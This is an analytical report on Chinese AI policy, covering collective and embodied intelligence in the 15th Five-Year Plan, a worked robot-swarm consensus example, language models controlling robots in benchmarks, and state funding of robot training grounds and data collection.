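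### Two uses in the 15th Five-Year Plan

In Chapter 12 of the new plan, under a heading on improving models and algorithms, the planners encourage innovation in "multimodal [AI], agents, embodied intelligence, collective intelligence" and other technologies, and then mention exploring paths to general AI. (Multimodal AI handles images, sound and other inputs as well as text.) The surrounding sentences are about model architecture, chips and cheaper training, so in this context collective intelligence most likely means several AI systems working together.

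The planners now seem to use "collective intelligence" to mean groups of agents rather than crowds of people, although they never say so. The list already names agents separately, so the term ought to add something to them, which could be human participation. But the Beihang researchers count open-source development as the human branch of collective intelligence, and Chapter 13 now covers it in its own sentence. There the planners promise to build up an open-source system and improve how it runs, without using the term.

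The other use is in the commercial space entry of a box on new industries. After items on reusable rockets and lighter structures, the planners call for work on "active space defence" and 群体智能操控 (usually translated as "collective intelligence control") to improve awareness of threats in space and guard against risk. The members of the collective are presumably satellites, since this work wouldn't need a crowd of internet users. Wu, Zheng and colleagues also put clusters of very small satellites first among their examples of unmanned swarms.

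The health-care phrase from 2017 is a reason for some caution, however. 群体智能操控 can mean control by or of a collective intelligence, if divided after the fourth character, or "intelligent control of groups", if divided after the second. On the second reading, the term "collective intelligence" does not occur here, and the planners only want software that can steer many satellites. A ground station could do that without any cooperation among the satellites. The entry has no detail that would settle which reading is right. On either reading, the neighbouring phrase about defence gives the entry a security purpose that the Chapter 12 entry lacks.

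### Simple members and capable members

*面向可信的群体智能与 AI智能体* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from Jin Yaochu's group, treats collective intelligence and "AI agent systems" as two separate families, a distinction the Beihang researchers blur. In collective intelligence, many simple members follow rules and sense only what is near them. Control is decentralised, the group organises itself, and it still works when some members fail. In AI agent systems, each member can reason, plan and use tools, and the members exchange language, images and sound as well as radio signals.

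Yan and colleagues describe the first family as bottom-up, meaning that members react to their neighbours and so produce a pattern across the whole group. They describe the second as top-down, meaning that a system interprets the goal, plans, assigns the parts and collects the results. A flock of starlings is bottom-up, and a building site with a foreman is top-down.

Even in their own account, the first family isn't purely bottom-up. Software at the top still splits the mission into smaller tasks, assigns them to the members and combines the results. The members decide only how to behave towards one another while they do the work. A system can therefore be self-organising for some decisions, such as steering, but not for others, such as choosing the goal.

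The two research groups would classify a team of language-model agents differently. Wu, Zheng and colleagues at Beihang would treat it as the next stage of collective intelligence. Yan and colleagues at Westlake would place it in the other family, though they see the two families converging in practice. The Five-Year Plan lists agents and collective intelligence separately, which looks more like the Westlake scheme. But the Beihang scheme better explains why both would appear in a list of routes to general AI, because groups of simple members following fixed rules are unlikely to lead there.

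### Four robots in a ring

A small calculation shows how local rules can produce agreement, and how that agreement can go wrong. It uses a flocking model, in which each member adjusts to those around it, similar to the models by Craig Reynolds (1987) and Tamás Vicsek (1995) that the Beihang researchers cite.

Four robots stand in a ring, and each can detect only the two beside it. In order around the ring, they face 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. In each round, every robot calculates how far each neighbour's heading is from its own, adds the two differences, and turns by a quarter of the sum. The first robot's neighbours face 20 and 40 degrees, so the differences are 10 and 30. A quarter of their sum is 10, so the robot turns to 20 degrees. The second robot's neighbours face 10 and 30 degrees, so the differences cancel and it stays at 20.

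| Round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 23.75 | 23.75 | 26.25 | 26.25 |

The gap between the highest and lowest headings shrinks from 30 degrees to 10 in the first round and halves in every round after that, and the robots settle at 25 degrees. No robot has access to the average heading or the number of robots. They reach the average because whenever one robot adds to its heading in response to a neighbour, the neighbour subtracts the same amount, so the four headings always sum to 100 degrees.

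One computer could do the same job faster by collecting the four headings, working out the average and ordering every robot to 25 in a single round. The final headings would be the same with either method. The methods differ in who decides, which becomes visible when something breaks. If the central computer fails, no robot gets an order. The ring doesn't depend on a central computer, and if the fourth robot switches off and its neighbours stop counting it, the other three settle at 20, the average of their own headings. This is what Yan and colleagues mean by robustness.

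A failed robot does much more harm if it doesn't go silent. Suppose the fourth robot's steering jams at 40 degrees while the others still see it and count it. The first round gives 20, 20, 30 and 40, and the second 25, 22.5, 30 and 40. Each working robot stops turning only when it faces exactly halfway between its neighbours, and all three can do that only at 40. After 21 rounds they are all within one degree of it. The three working robots have followed their rule, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. An operator could use the same effect on purpose to steer the whole group by holding one robot's heading fixed. Under central control the jam does little damage, because the computer orders 25, three robots obey, and the fourth is visibly wrong.

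Yan and colleagues discuss the general form of this problem, in which a faulty or hostile member misleads the rest. One remedy they describe is neighbour filtering, where each member compares the messages it gets and discards the extreme ones. In a simple version, each robot ignores the highest heading above its own and the lowest one below. In the ring, the first robot ignores the 40 and turns to 20. The second and third each have one neighbour with a higher heading and one with a lower heading, so they ignore both and never turn. The jammed robot no longer pulls the others towards its heading, but they end at 20, 20 and 30 and never agree.

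If every robot can see all the others, the same filter works, and the three working robots settle at 25 while the fourth stays at 40. This requires more communication links. Four robots need only six instead of four, but a hundred would need 4,950 instead of 100, so designers have to choose how many to include.

### Putting the term to the test

The 2017 drafters had in mind **an open-source project** such as Linux, and two of their six platforms are for software built by a crowd. Wu, Zheng and colleagues also count such a project as collective intelligence. It doesn't meet the Westlake definition, because programmers are not simple members with fixed rules. It also has a central authority. The Beihang researchers describe a small core and a large periphery, with ranks that let some people report faults, some submit code, and fewer merge it or release a new version. Contributors choose their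 own work, but the core decides what is included.

A drone light show in which one computer steers hundreds of machines has almost no collective intelligence. Each drone flies a route worked out for it, without making decisions or needing to sense its neighbours, so the show doesn't meet Yan and colleagues' definition. It also isn't a swarm, if a swarm is a group of unmanned machines that coordinate with one another. The case is a little less clear under the Beihang definition, which includes central planning of many machines' routes among its methods but also requires members to coordinate of their own accord. If the drones corrected their own spacing when a gust hit, that part of the show would qualify.

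**A robot fleet that shares one cloud model** may or may not count as collective intelligence. Hannas and colleagues describe a car factory in which mobile robots would pass data to one another and to a central AI "line director", and learn as they work. These robots share both their learning and their task. Ten robots in ten warehouses that only download the same update each night share a model but never cooperate. The 2017 drafters put joint computing for cloud-connected robots under hybrid human-machine intelligence, not under collective intelligence. Federated learning counts as collective even with a server in the middle, but its participants decide for themselves whether to join and what to share, which a company's robots cannot do. In the ring, a jammed robot needs many rounds to pull its neighbours off course, whereas a bad update reaches every robot in the fleet at once.

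**A team of coding agents** is the case that current policy most needs to classify. In a common arrangement, one agent splits up the job, others write and test the parts, and the first puts the result together. Yan and colleagues would call this a top-down agent system. As in the light show, one member directs the rest, but these members could do a good deal without direction. If the agents instead picked tasks from a shared list and checked one another's work, the team would be closer to the open-source project, with software in place of volunteers.

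The Beihang definition requires an ability beyond that of any single member, which suggests a further check. Ten agents that each write a tenth of a program finish sooner than one, but the gain is only in speed. To show collective intelligence, the team would have to solve problems that one of its agents could not solve with the same total computing time. Officials have less need to settle whether a team qualifies, since each member probably meets the May 2026 policy's definition of an agent, whatever they call the group.

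## The claim that bodies and groups lead to general AI

In Chapter 12 of the Five-Year Plan, embodied and collective intelligence appear just before a clause about exploring paths to general AI. The planners do not explain the connection. A theory that Hannas and colleagues described in December 2025, before the legislature adopted the plan, could account for it. They attribute the theory to China's leading scientists and officials. In the United States and Europe, they write, many scientists and companies expect general AI to come from large language models. In China they find a broader vision, in which machines also have to learn by acting in the world. Their argument has four steps:

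1. Human-level intelligence is a product of brain, body and environment interacting.
2. Language models learn from people's descriptions of the world and lack this interaction, and more data and computing power may never make up for it.
3. Robots, vehicles and other machines that act do have it, and networked machines can share what each has learned.
4. China, which is building such machines with state support, therefore has a second path to general AI.

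### What the scientists said

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began studying AI in 1978, is the clearest advocate of the first step. In June 2025 he wrote in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, that people learn and decide "through interaction with the physical environment" as well as by thinking. He expected embodied intelligence to lift AI to the level of general AI. A shorter version of the argument, that AI has to move from "say it" to "do it", appears in the subtitle of *AI's Next Leap* (2024), a profile of Zhang by the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

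Hannas and colleagues quote Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science and technology, who said in July 2023 that models like ChatGPT "are not the final form" of large AI models and that "multimodal embodied intelligence" was more advanced. The same month, Lu Cewu and Wang He, who wrote the China Computer Federation's definition, called the lack of physical interaction a "bottleneck on the path to AGI". A year later, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua complained that language models waste computing power and cannot "truly understand the physical world".

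In 2023 Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, named three paths to general AI: models built on big data and computing power, embodied models, and emulation of the brain. He thinks combining large models with the physical world can lead to general AI. In March 2024 Wu also wanted China to explore general AI "in multiple ways", including embodied intelligence and "distributed group intelligence".

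In 2025, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the strongest claim, calling embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". His claim was about AI's long-term development, though, and did not mention general AI.

A single general AI without a body would refute the claim that embodiment is the only way to general AI. If embodiment is one path of several, as Huang and Wu hold, progress in language models only makes it less urgent. Zheng and colleagues also take this milder view. They call embodied intelligence "one of the key paths" to machines that think and act like people, and they expect language models to speed it up. Hannas and colleagues sum up the scientists' view as "the best and, perhaps, only way", which describes Tan's position better than that of most others on their list.

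The idea isn't unique to China either. Hannas and colleagues mention a 2023 paper, co-written by Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI researchers in the West, which argues that most of the work towards general AI is matching the perception and movement of animals. China may be distinctive in how much official support it gives the idea.

### Interaction without a body

Anyone who accepts the first step has to decide what counts as a world. If simulations count, as they do for Hannas and colleagues, then a program that tries moves in an unfamiliar puzzle and learns from the results is already interacting with an environment. Language models can now do this very well.

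OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model without a body, in September 2026. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn to handle unfamiliar abstract environments, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On average, it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people. It got that score using OpenAI's own software to connect it to the test, and scored 62.7% with the neutral standard software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks people may one day date the creation of general AI to about this model. The test's organisers disagree because, they say, closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

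Zhang Bo could use the organisers' objection, but it raises the question of whether virtual worlds count. If they do, language models have the interaction they are supposed to lack, and the second step fails. If only the physical world counts, the second step may hold, but the argument then needs evidence that dealing with weight, friction and breakable objects develops a kind of intelligence that software environments cannot.

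### A language model in a robot's body

Researchers can now test part of this claim directly, because general language models can steer robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested nine of these models by having them control a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

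OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the nine models, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. Astra also succeeded in every episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The nine models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

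Believers in embodiment can cite the pattern of failures as evidence. The models did well when the hard part was working out what to do, but badly when it was grasping objects. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that, in a side experiment, testers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The models can presumably explain what "fragile" means, but most did not reliably handle the dish with care, which is roughly what one would expect from Zhang Yaqin's complaint.

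But some of the trouble comes from the connection between model and machine. Laurente-Ticong also describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with better software, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement did not come from a better understanding of bottles.

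These systems still struggle with longer jobs. Robots' Last Exam, a test with first results published on 28 November 2026, uses complete workflows from settings such as cafés, shops and warehouses. According to *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a news report from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, none of nine models completed any of the 16 workflows when controlling a simulated robot with a realistic body. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Fable 5.2 completed five. It also completed 46 of 80 single operations when testers prepared the starting state.

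A model can complete most single steps and still score zero on every workflow, because one mistake is enough to fail a workflow. If a workflow needs eight operations, and each succeeds 57.5% of the time regardless of the others, the whole workflow succeeds about 1% of the time. Such a model would still be too unreliable for café work.

The trend in scores counts against the second step more than any single score does. The September version of Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' test, which gives credit for partial progress, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks in an index, and language models now hold its top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On the five benchmarks the company has tracked longest, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from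 25% to 43% in three months. Playground also finds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Still, this evidence suggests that a lack of physical experience has held language models back much less than Wu, Lu and Wang expected in 2023.

### What the bodies contribute

Robots supply something that language models lack, but so far it looks more like motor skill than general intelligence. In Artificial Analysis' test, a separate controller kept the humanoid upright. Anthropic found in July 2026 that its models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. In Chinese policy terms, the language model was a fairly good "brain" but needed a separate controller as its "cerebellum".

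Two months later Astra could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The model still paused for seconds between movements and was too large to run on board a robot. Roboticists in the article disagree about whether one large model will eventually do everything. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, also lists delay and unreliability as limits, but its author suspects that engineers will overcome them.

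The move from skilled bodies to general intelligence is the step that most needs evidence. In current systems, general abilities come mostly from the language model. Figure, an American humanoid robot maker, uses OpenAI's models for the reasoning parts of its robots' tasks, according to Epoch AI. Huang Tiejun's work is similar. He co-wrote *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models that also handle images serve as a robot's "embodied brain". Pu Muming, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom Hannas and colleagues count among the supporters, says that a language model "can serve as the brain of the robot". This version of the theory is plausible, but it makes embodiment an addition to language models, so a country behind in language models would be behind on this path too.

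Many robots also learn in a way that fits the theory badly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that engineers usually train a model on recordings of somebody steering the robot through a task hundreds of times. The robot has a body, but it learns from a fixed collection of data, which is what Lu and Wang disliked about "Internet AI".

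Hannas and colleagues list the supply of data among the theoretical advantages of embodiment, since a machine in the physical world can learn from anything it meets. In practice such data is scarce. In *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a review in the journal of China's natural science foundation, Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026) hope that embodied research will advance general AI, but the first obstacle they name is collecting good data. They add that embodied models are hard to build and train.

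Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* adds a useful comparison from RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and badly on precise ones, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models were better at precision and could not cope with changes in what the task meant. Experience with bodies had made them skilful at particular things, and reading had made Astra general. (The ranking depended heavily on the mix of tasks, and Playground reports large gains on precision since then.)

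Some Chinese philosophers doubt the goal of embodied general AI. In *圣杯战争* ("The Grail War"), Xue Shaohua and Liu Xiaoli regard it as one of three obsessions that drive up demand for computing power, and write of an "embodied–general paradox". The paradox is presumably that a body ties an intelligence to particular abilities and surroundings, so the more the intelligence depends on its body, the less general it becomes. What a warehouse robot learns about balancing on concrete, for example, is of little use to an underwater robot. Xue and Liu would settle for machines that understand their own local world and act independently within it.

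Near the end of their report, Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment "per se will not lead automatically to AGI", citing the Georgetown neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber. They also say it is hard to determine how much of the Chinese research will bring general AI closer and how much will simply produce more useful robots. The first step of the argument could still hold, since a body could be necessary without being enough. But counting robots, laboratories or action plans does not show how far China has progressed along the second path.

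### The case for groups is thinner

The scientists say much less about collective intelligence than about embodied intelligence, though the plan puts the two side by side. Of the ten entries in Hannas and colleagues' list of expert statements, only Wu Zhaohui's mentions groups. Hannas and colleagues themselves argue that networked machines could shorten the path to general AI by sharing in real time what each learns from different surroundings.

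Pooling experience from many robots would help if the obstacle to general AI were a shortage of experience. A thousand robots that each open a different kind of door can collect as much experience in a day as one robot would in years. Whether the result is broader intelligence or only great skill at opening doors depends on the model that learns from that experience.

Groups could also contribute by solving problems that no member can solve alone. This is closer to what Chinese researchers mean by collective intelligence, but Hannas and colleagues present no experiment showing that robots can do it. Their nearest example is BrainNet, a system from the Shenzhen company UBTECH that lets humanoids work as a group. BrainNet relies partly on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, so the group route also relies on language models.

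### Half a sentence in the plan

The Chinese state mentions general AI in the plan without committing itself to a theory of how to achieve it. The planners don't say that the technologies listed before the clause on general AI are the paths to it. They set no date or indicator for general AI, and the verb "explore" commits them to very little.

City documents are more explicit. In May 2023 the Beijing government called for exploring new paths to general AI, including general agents, embodied intelligence and brain-like intelligence. Shanghai's 2025 call for projects on general AI began with computing facilities for training embodied systems. According to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), it also listed group intelligence as a subfield. The national planners probably knew these precedents, and the similar wording is the best textual evidence that they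 see embodied and collective intelligence as possible routes to general AI. Beijing's inclusion of brain-like intelligence also shows that officials were hedging from the beginning.

### What Beijing wants from AI

Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, makes the boldest claim about the state's intentions, that general AI is a top priority for the Party and that the leadership treats frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy. He has solid evidence that parts of the state take general AI seriously. For example, since 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries have backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works on agents with human-like core cognitive abilities.

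His evidence about the central leadership is weaker. He admits that Xi Jinping did not use the term in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, but argues that Xi took the ambition for granted. He reads a "tacit endorsement" into Xi's remarks of April 2025. He also cites a June 2025 meeting at which MIIT officials discussed "general large models" (通用大模型) alongside "industry-specific" ones. In that pairing, "general" most naturally means "not built for a single industry", so a chatbot that can help both a bank and a steelworks would qualify even if it were far from general AI.

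Johnson's reading of the AI Plus opinions has the same problem. He infers from their references to agents and foundation models that the State Council has made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. But the opinions' numerical goals are for the adoption of smart devices and agents, and officials could meet them with today's systems.

Arcesati, at MERICS, describes different priorities in an account written before the legislature adopted the plan. She says the leadership wants AI to raise productivity in industries such as manufacturing, mining and chemicals, and to end China's dependence on foreign chips. She does not include general AI among these aims, and she contrasts them with the billions that the United States is spending on superintelligence. She uses "embodied" to mean AI inside cities, factories and even human bodies.

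This fits the targets well, but it can't settle the matter either. Arcesati's short commentary discusses what to expect from the plan and doesn't argue that Beijing has rejected general AI. Much of her evidence is also consistent with Beijing wanting both. For example, she cites a Bloomberg report of up to 60 billion euros in further subsidies for chip companies, but a laboratory trying to build general AI needs chips at least as much as a steelworks does.

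A third possibility is that Beijing values machines in the physical world for their own sake. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) write in *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that Beijing expects "true AI dominance" to come from systems that can operate autonomously in the physical world. On this view, a country could lead in AI by having the best robots, whether or not any model counted as general. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, spoke in similar terms in Global Times' *From digital to embodied intelligence* (2026). He described a shift from information intelligence to embodied physical intelligence that would bring industrial opportunities and new safety problems.

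Hannas and colleagues reply that Chinese policymakers need not choose between practical uses and general AI. They point to an earlier Chinese programme linking brain research to AI, which was meant to fund its more ambitious science with income from medical applications. Robot sales to factories could pay for research in the same way. That is a reasonable guess, but it shows only that the two aims are compatible, not that officials pursue both with equal conviction.

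### What the paper counts measure

Hannas and colleagues also searched several large databases for academic papers with at least one author affiliated in China and any of five Chinese and English phrases meaning embodied intelligence or embodied AI in the title or abstract. Their data run from January 2022 to September 2025, with the last quarter incomplete. The number of papers rose briefly in the first quarter of 2023, grew continuously from the next quarter, and spiked in the second quarter of 2025.

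They link the first rise to the opening of embodied AI centres in Beijing and Shanghai. But by their own timeline the Beijing centre opened in November 2023, too late to explain papers from January to March. The 2025 spike came just after the premier first used the term "embodied intelligence" in a Government Work Report, which may simply have given researchers who had long worked on robot learning a new reason to put it in their abstracts.

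The totals support the same conclusion. Tsinghua, the leading institution, has 43 papers over nearly four years, about one a month. A university its size surely produced more research than this on machines that perceive and act, so the search probably measures use of the label as much as the amount of work. The search included no term meaning general AI, and the paper gives no comparison with other countries or with Chinese papers on language models. The counts are decent evidence that the topic became fashionable among Chinese researchers, but they provide almost no evidence about why the state supports it.

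Official targets and grades are more informative. Beijing's headline targets for 2027 are for numbers of firms, mass-produced products, large-scale uses and units, and the city could meet all of them with machines that do one job well. If officials backed robots mainly as a route to general AI, one would expect them to reward robots for handling unfamiliar tasks, as the Shanghai grading guide does with its top grade.

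## How the state builds a robotics industry

China's central ministries mostly steer the robot industry by naming priorities, setting quotas and favouring provinces and firms that perform well. Cities, provinces, state-owned firms and private companies account for most of the visible spending. The officials who set targets therefore often do not have to find uses for the robots, which may be one reason production has grown much faster than the useful work robots do.

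### Industrial robots and humanoids

China leads the world in ordinary industrial robots, but this is weak evidence about how its humanoids will do. The International Federation of Robotics' statement *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports about 2 million industrial robots working in Chinese factories, around 4.5 times as many as in Japan. China accounts for 54% of the world's yearly installations. Chinese suppliers had 57% of their home market in 2024, up from 30% in 2020. China's output of industrial robots rose 26% in the first ten months of 2026, according to official statistics in *Производство промышленных роботов в Китае выросло на 26%* (2026), a report from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

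Most of these machines stand in one place and repeat one job. They have fewer joints than a humanoid, so they are easier to control, faster and more reliable. The federation, which represents the established robot industry, expects industrial robots to remain the backbone of fast, precise production. It does not expect humanoids to become general helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

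China still makes far fewer humanoids than industrial robots. A 2026 MERICS report on embodied AI puts Chinese output in 2025 at 12,800 humanoids, against annual production of 556,000 industrial robots, or about one humanoid for every 43. Even 100,000 humanoids a year would be less than a fifth of industrial robot production.

### The 2023 guidance and the future-industry label

In its 2023 opinions on humanoid robots, MIIT set goals of batch production and two or three globally influential companies by 2025, and a secure supply chain and large-scale production by 2027. It did not specify how many robots should be made. Chinese makers met the batch-production goal in 2025, although MERICS still describes most humanoid use as small trials at single sites.

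The listing of embodied intelligence as a future industry in March 2025 was a signal to local officials, though it gave no company a right to money. In its August 2026 report on training grounds, CAICT counted more than 40 local policy documents from 18 provinces that support such sites, issued between 2024 and June 2026. Some of them are older than the listing, but it probably encouraged provinces that had not yet started.

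### Shared centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou

Beijing and Shanghai each have a "national-local" innovation centre that does work many robot makers need but few could afford alone. Government bodies guide the centres, and companies and research institutes take part. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, reports that the Beijing centre released Huisi Kaiwu (慧思开物), software meant to let one AI model run different robots and do many kinds of task. More than 120 mainstream robot models train in over 30 settings at the centre's base, according to Newsgd's *Data drives embodied intelligence at robots' training base in Beijing* (2026).

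The Shanghai centre led construction of the Kylin training ground, which opened in January 2025 as the country's first for humanoids of different designs. It now has branches in several provinces, and more than 200 AI and robotics firms have gathered in the business community around it. The size of that community suggests the site is useful, but the number of firms using its data in products would be better evidence.

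Hangzhou has the national pilot base for embodied intelligence. At a pilot base, engineers take a design from working prototype towards mass production, checking whether it withstands constant use and whether every copy performs the same way. State firms lead the base, with robot makers and user companies as partners. It has over 140 robots and more than 40 settings, including power inspection, moving goods and elderly care.

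Two researchers from CCID, a research institute under MIIT, point out in China Electronics News that this is the only national base of its kind, and that China has over 3,500 companies in the field. Beijing's first pilot platform for humanoids can make 5,000 units a year, a capacity they consider small. They also found that some platforms offer only practice in a single setting, without the standard tests and engineering help that a maker needs before mass production.

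### Funds, vouchers and city plans

Guidance funds invest public money in venture capital and try to attract more from local governments and private investors. MERICS puts the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund and three regional funds at 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) over 20 years. That total covers other emerging technologies as well as robotics, and part of it presumably depends on outside investors.

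City and district schemes are smaller but easier to trace. Shenzhen gave out nearly 200 million yuan of vouchers in 2025 to make it cheaper for firms to train AI models. Shanghai's plan provides for shared platforms for computing, training, pilot production, investment and leasing, as well as subsidies for research and sales. Its districts add their own subsidies. In February 2026 Minhang district offered to cover up to 30% of the research cost of core parts such as sensors, joints and chips, capped at 30 million yuan.

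Minhang district subsidises a part only if it involves the firm's own intellectual property and has reached the market. It also supports firms that buy embodied products from unaffiliated sellers, provided they have adapted the products and put them to use. These conditions should exclude companies that only relabel old machines or sell robots to their own subsidiaries. Subsidies on these terms would produce better evidence of demand than Beijing's headline targets.

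### Inside a training ground

Most training grounds consist of mock workplaces, such as a car production line, a kitchen or a supermarket aisle. The work there usually goes like this:

1. Staff choose a task, for example moving parts from a tray to a rack, and write down exactly how to do it.
2. An operator steers the robot through the task many times, often with a virtual-reality headset or a second arm that the robot copies. The robot records camera images, joint angles and forces.
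3. Other staff cut the recording into steps, label each one and align the clocks of the different sensors.
4. Checkers remove bad recordings. Some sites keep the failures, because a model can learn from a dropped cup and the recovery after it.
5. Engineers train a model on the data, try it on a robot in the same mock workplace, and collect more examples of whatever it got wrong.

Many sites cannot yet do all of step 5, and some leave testing to their customers. These sites risk spending months recording a task before anyone finds out whether the recordings help.

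By the end of June 2026, CAICT counted over 70 training grounds in operation and 46 planned or under construction. Some belong to companies, such as the robot maker AgiBot and the online retailer JD.com. For others, a local government offers land, money or favourable policies, and a company or innovation centre runs the site. A ground of several thousand square metres costs from tens of millions to over 100 million yuan to build, and the robots are the largest expense.

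It isn't clear whether the sites can pay for themselves. In CAICT's ideal case, a site that cost 50 million yuan and sells all of the 100,000 hours of data it records each year needs more than three years to recover the investment. Most sites are less than a year old, and CAICT suggests that they can rely on subsidies, school visits and robot performances in the short term. A site in Sichuan already supplies robot guides to a museum and an ice festival.

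### How much data robots need

Robot data is scarce because the internet has no archive of touch, force and movement to match its text, so companies have to record it from scratch. CAICT estimates that a robot model would need about 10 million hours of data for a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT. The world has between 100,000 and 1 million hours of high-quality data.

The 10 million figure circulates as a CAICT estimate, but CAICT's footnote credits a post on the blogging site Substack. The calculation is simple enough to follow:

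- The model has 55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). By a rule from language models, it needs 1.1 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or of a movement.
- The robot makes 8 control decisions a second, with 3 tokens each. That is 24 tokens a second, or 86,400 an hour.
- Dividing 1.1 trillion by 86,400 gives about 12.7 million hours.
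- A robot that records 2 useful hours a day for 300 days a year produces 600 hours, so the job needs about 21,200 robots for a year.

Every assumption in this calculation could be wrong by a lot. A robot that makes 24 decisions a second would need only a third of the hours. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from text, and nobody knows whether it applies to movement. The calculation also leaves out videos of people at work, which companies now use heavily. In April 2026 the American company Generalist AI trained a model on just over 500,000 hours of real data, about a twentieth of the estimated requirement, and it averaged 99% success on narrow tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones.

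Other experts put the need much lower. Zhang Lihua of Fudan University told Science and Technology Daily that developers worldwide need about 1.2 million hours of high-quality data and that the industry produces 250,000 to 300,000 hours a month. If 1.2 million hours is a one-off need, the industry could meet it in four to five months at that rate.

CAICT also expects the training grounds already operating to record about 10 million hours in 2026. If they do, Chinese sites could close the gap in about a year. Cost isn't an obvious barrier. Steering real robots remotely costs about 275 yuan per usable hour at large sites, so 10 million hours would cost about 2.75 billion yuan, or 0.3% of the guidance funds' headline total.

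Collecting useful data is harder than collecting many hours of it. Developers at Alibaba found that 81% of the data from one type of arm in a public dataset failed a check on whether the recorded commands matched the robot's movements. Training grounds also tend to choose the same easy tasks, such as folding towels and tidying tables. CAICT would like more of them to try pulling tangled wet clothes from a washing machine and hanging them up. A model trained on one robot also often performs much worse on another, because robots have different joints, cameras and hands.

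Cheaper ways to collect data have drawbacks. In the city of Suqian, JD.com gives residents head cameras to film their housework. This needs no robot, so it can produce far more hours of data, but the videos don't record joint angles or motor commands. Engineers have to reconstruct the hand movements and convert them into movements that a robot can make. Hand-held grippers with sensors are a compromise, because the person holds a tool similar to the robot's hand.

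In late August 2026, companies meeting with the National Data Administration asked for public data infrastructure for embodied AI and common data standards, according to MLex's *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026). After another meeting on 10 September, the agency said it would write such standards, guide local authorities and support companies that invest more in data (Stan, 2026, *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI*). The government had finalised a wider plan for industry datasets on 8 June, and CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026) translates a draft of it.

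MIIT's AI standards committee has overseen an industry standard on the quality of embodied datasets and is preparing another that would rate training grounds with up to five stars. Common units, file formats and coordinate systems should make it easier to combine data from different sites. But data from a gripper won't fit a five-fingered hand, and companies may still be unwilling to share. CAICT says firms regard their collection methods as some of their most valuable know-how and fear losing their lead.

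### The June 2026 campaign

In June 2026, MIIT and SASAC launched a campaign that requires state firms and ten provincial-level governments to find workplaces for robots. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* (2026) reports that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and seven other provinces and cities must each select at least 20 real workplaces, for a total of at least 200. Each participating central state firm must select at least ten. Plans were due by 30 June and final reports by 30 November.

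At each site, the user and a robot maker lead a group that also includes parts suppliers and researchers. The group agrees on the task, the technical requirements and who will own the results. The user or an outside body then measures success rates, speed, safety, reliability and cost. If the robot passes, the province or state firm is supposed to copy the system to similar sites. An engineer at the robot company EngineAI told the overseas edition of People's Daily that robot makers had not understood workplaces and users had not understood the technology.

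The official template for the work plans includes a sample task in which a humanoid robot takes over from workers who plug in and unplug test connectors at the end of a battery production line. The connectors carry several hundred volts, and the workers risk electric arcs. The robot must recognise the connectors at least 98% of the time, place them within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds per operation and succeed at least 99% of the time. The sample target is ten robots by November.

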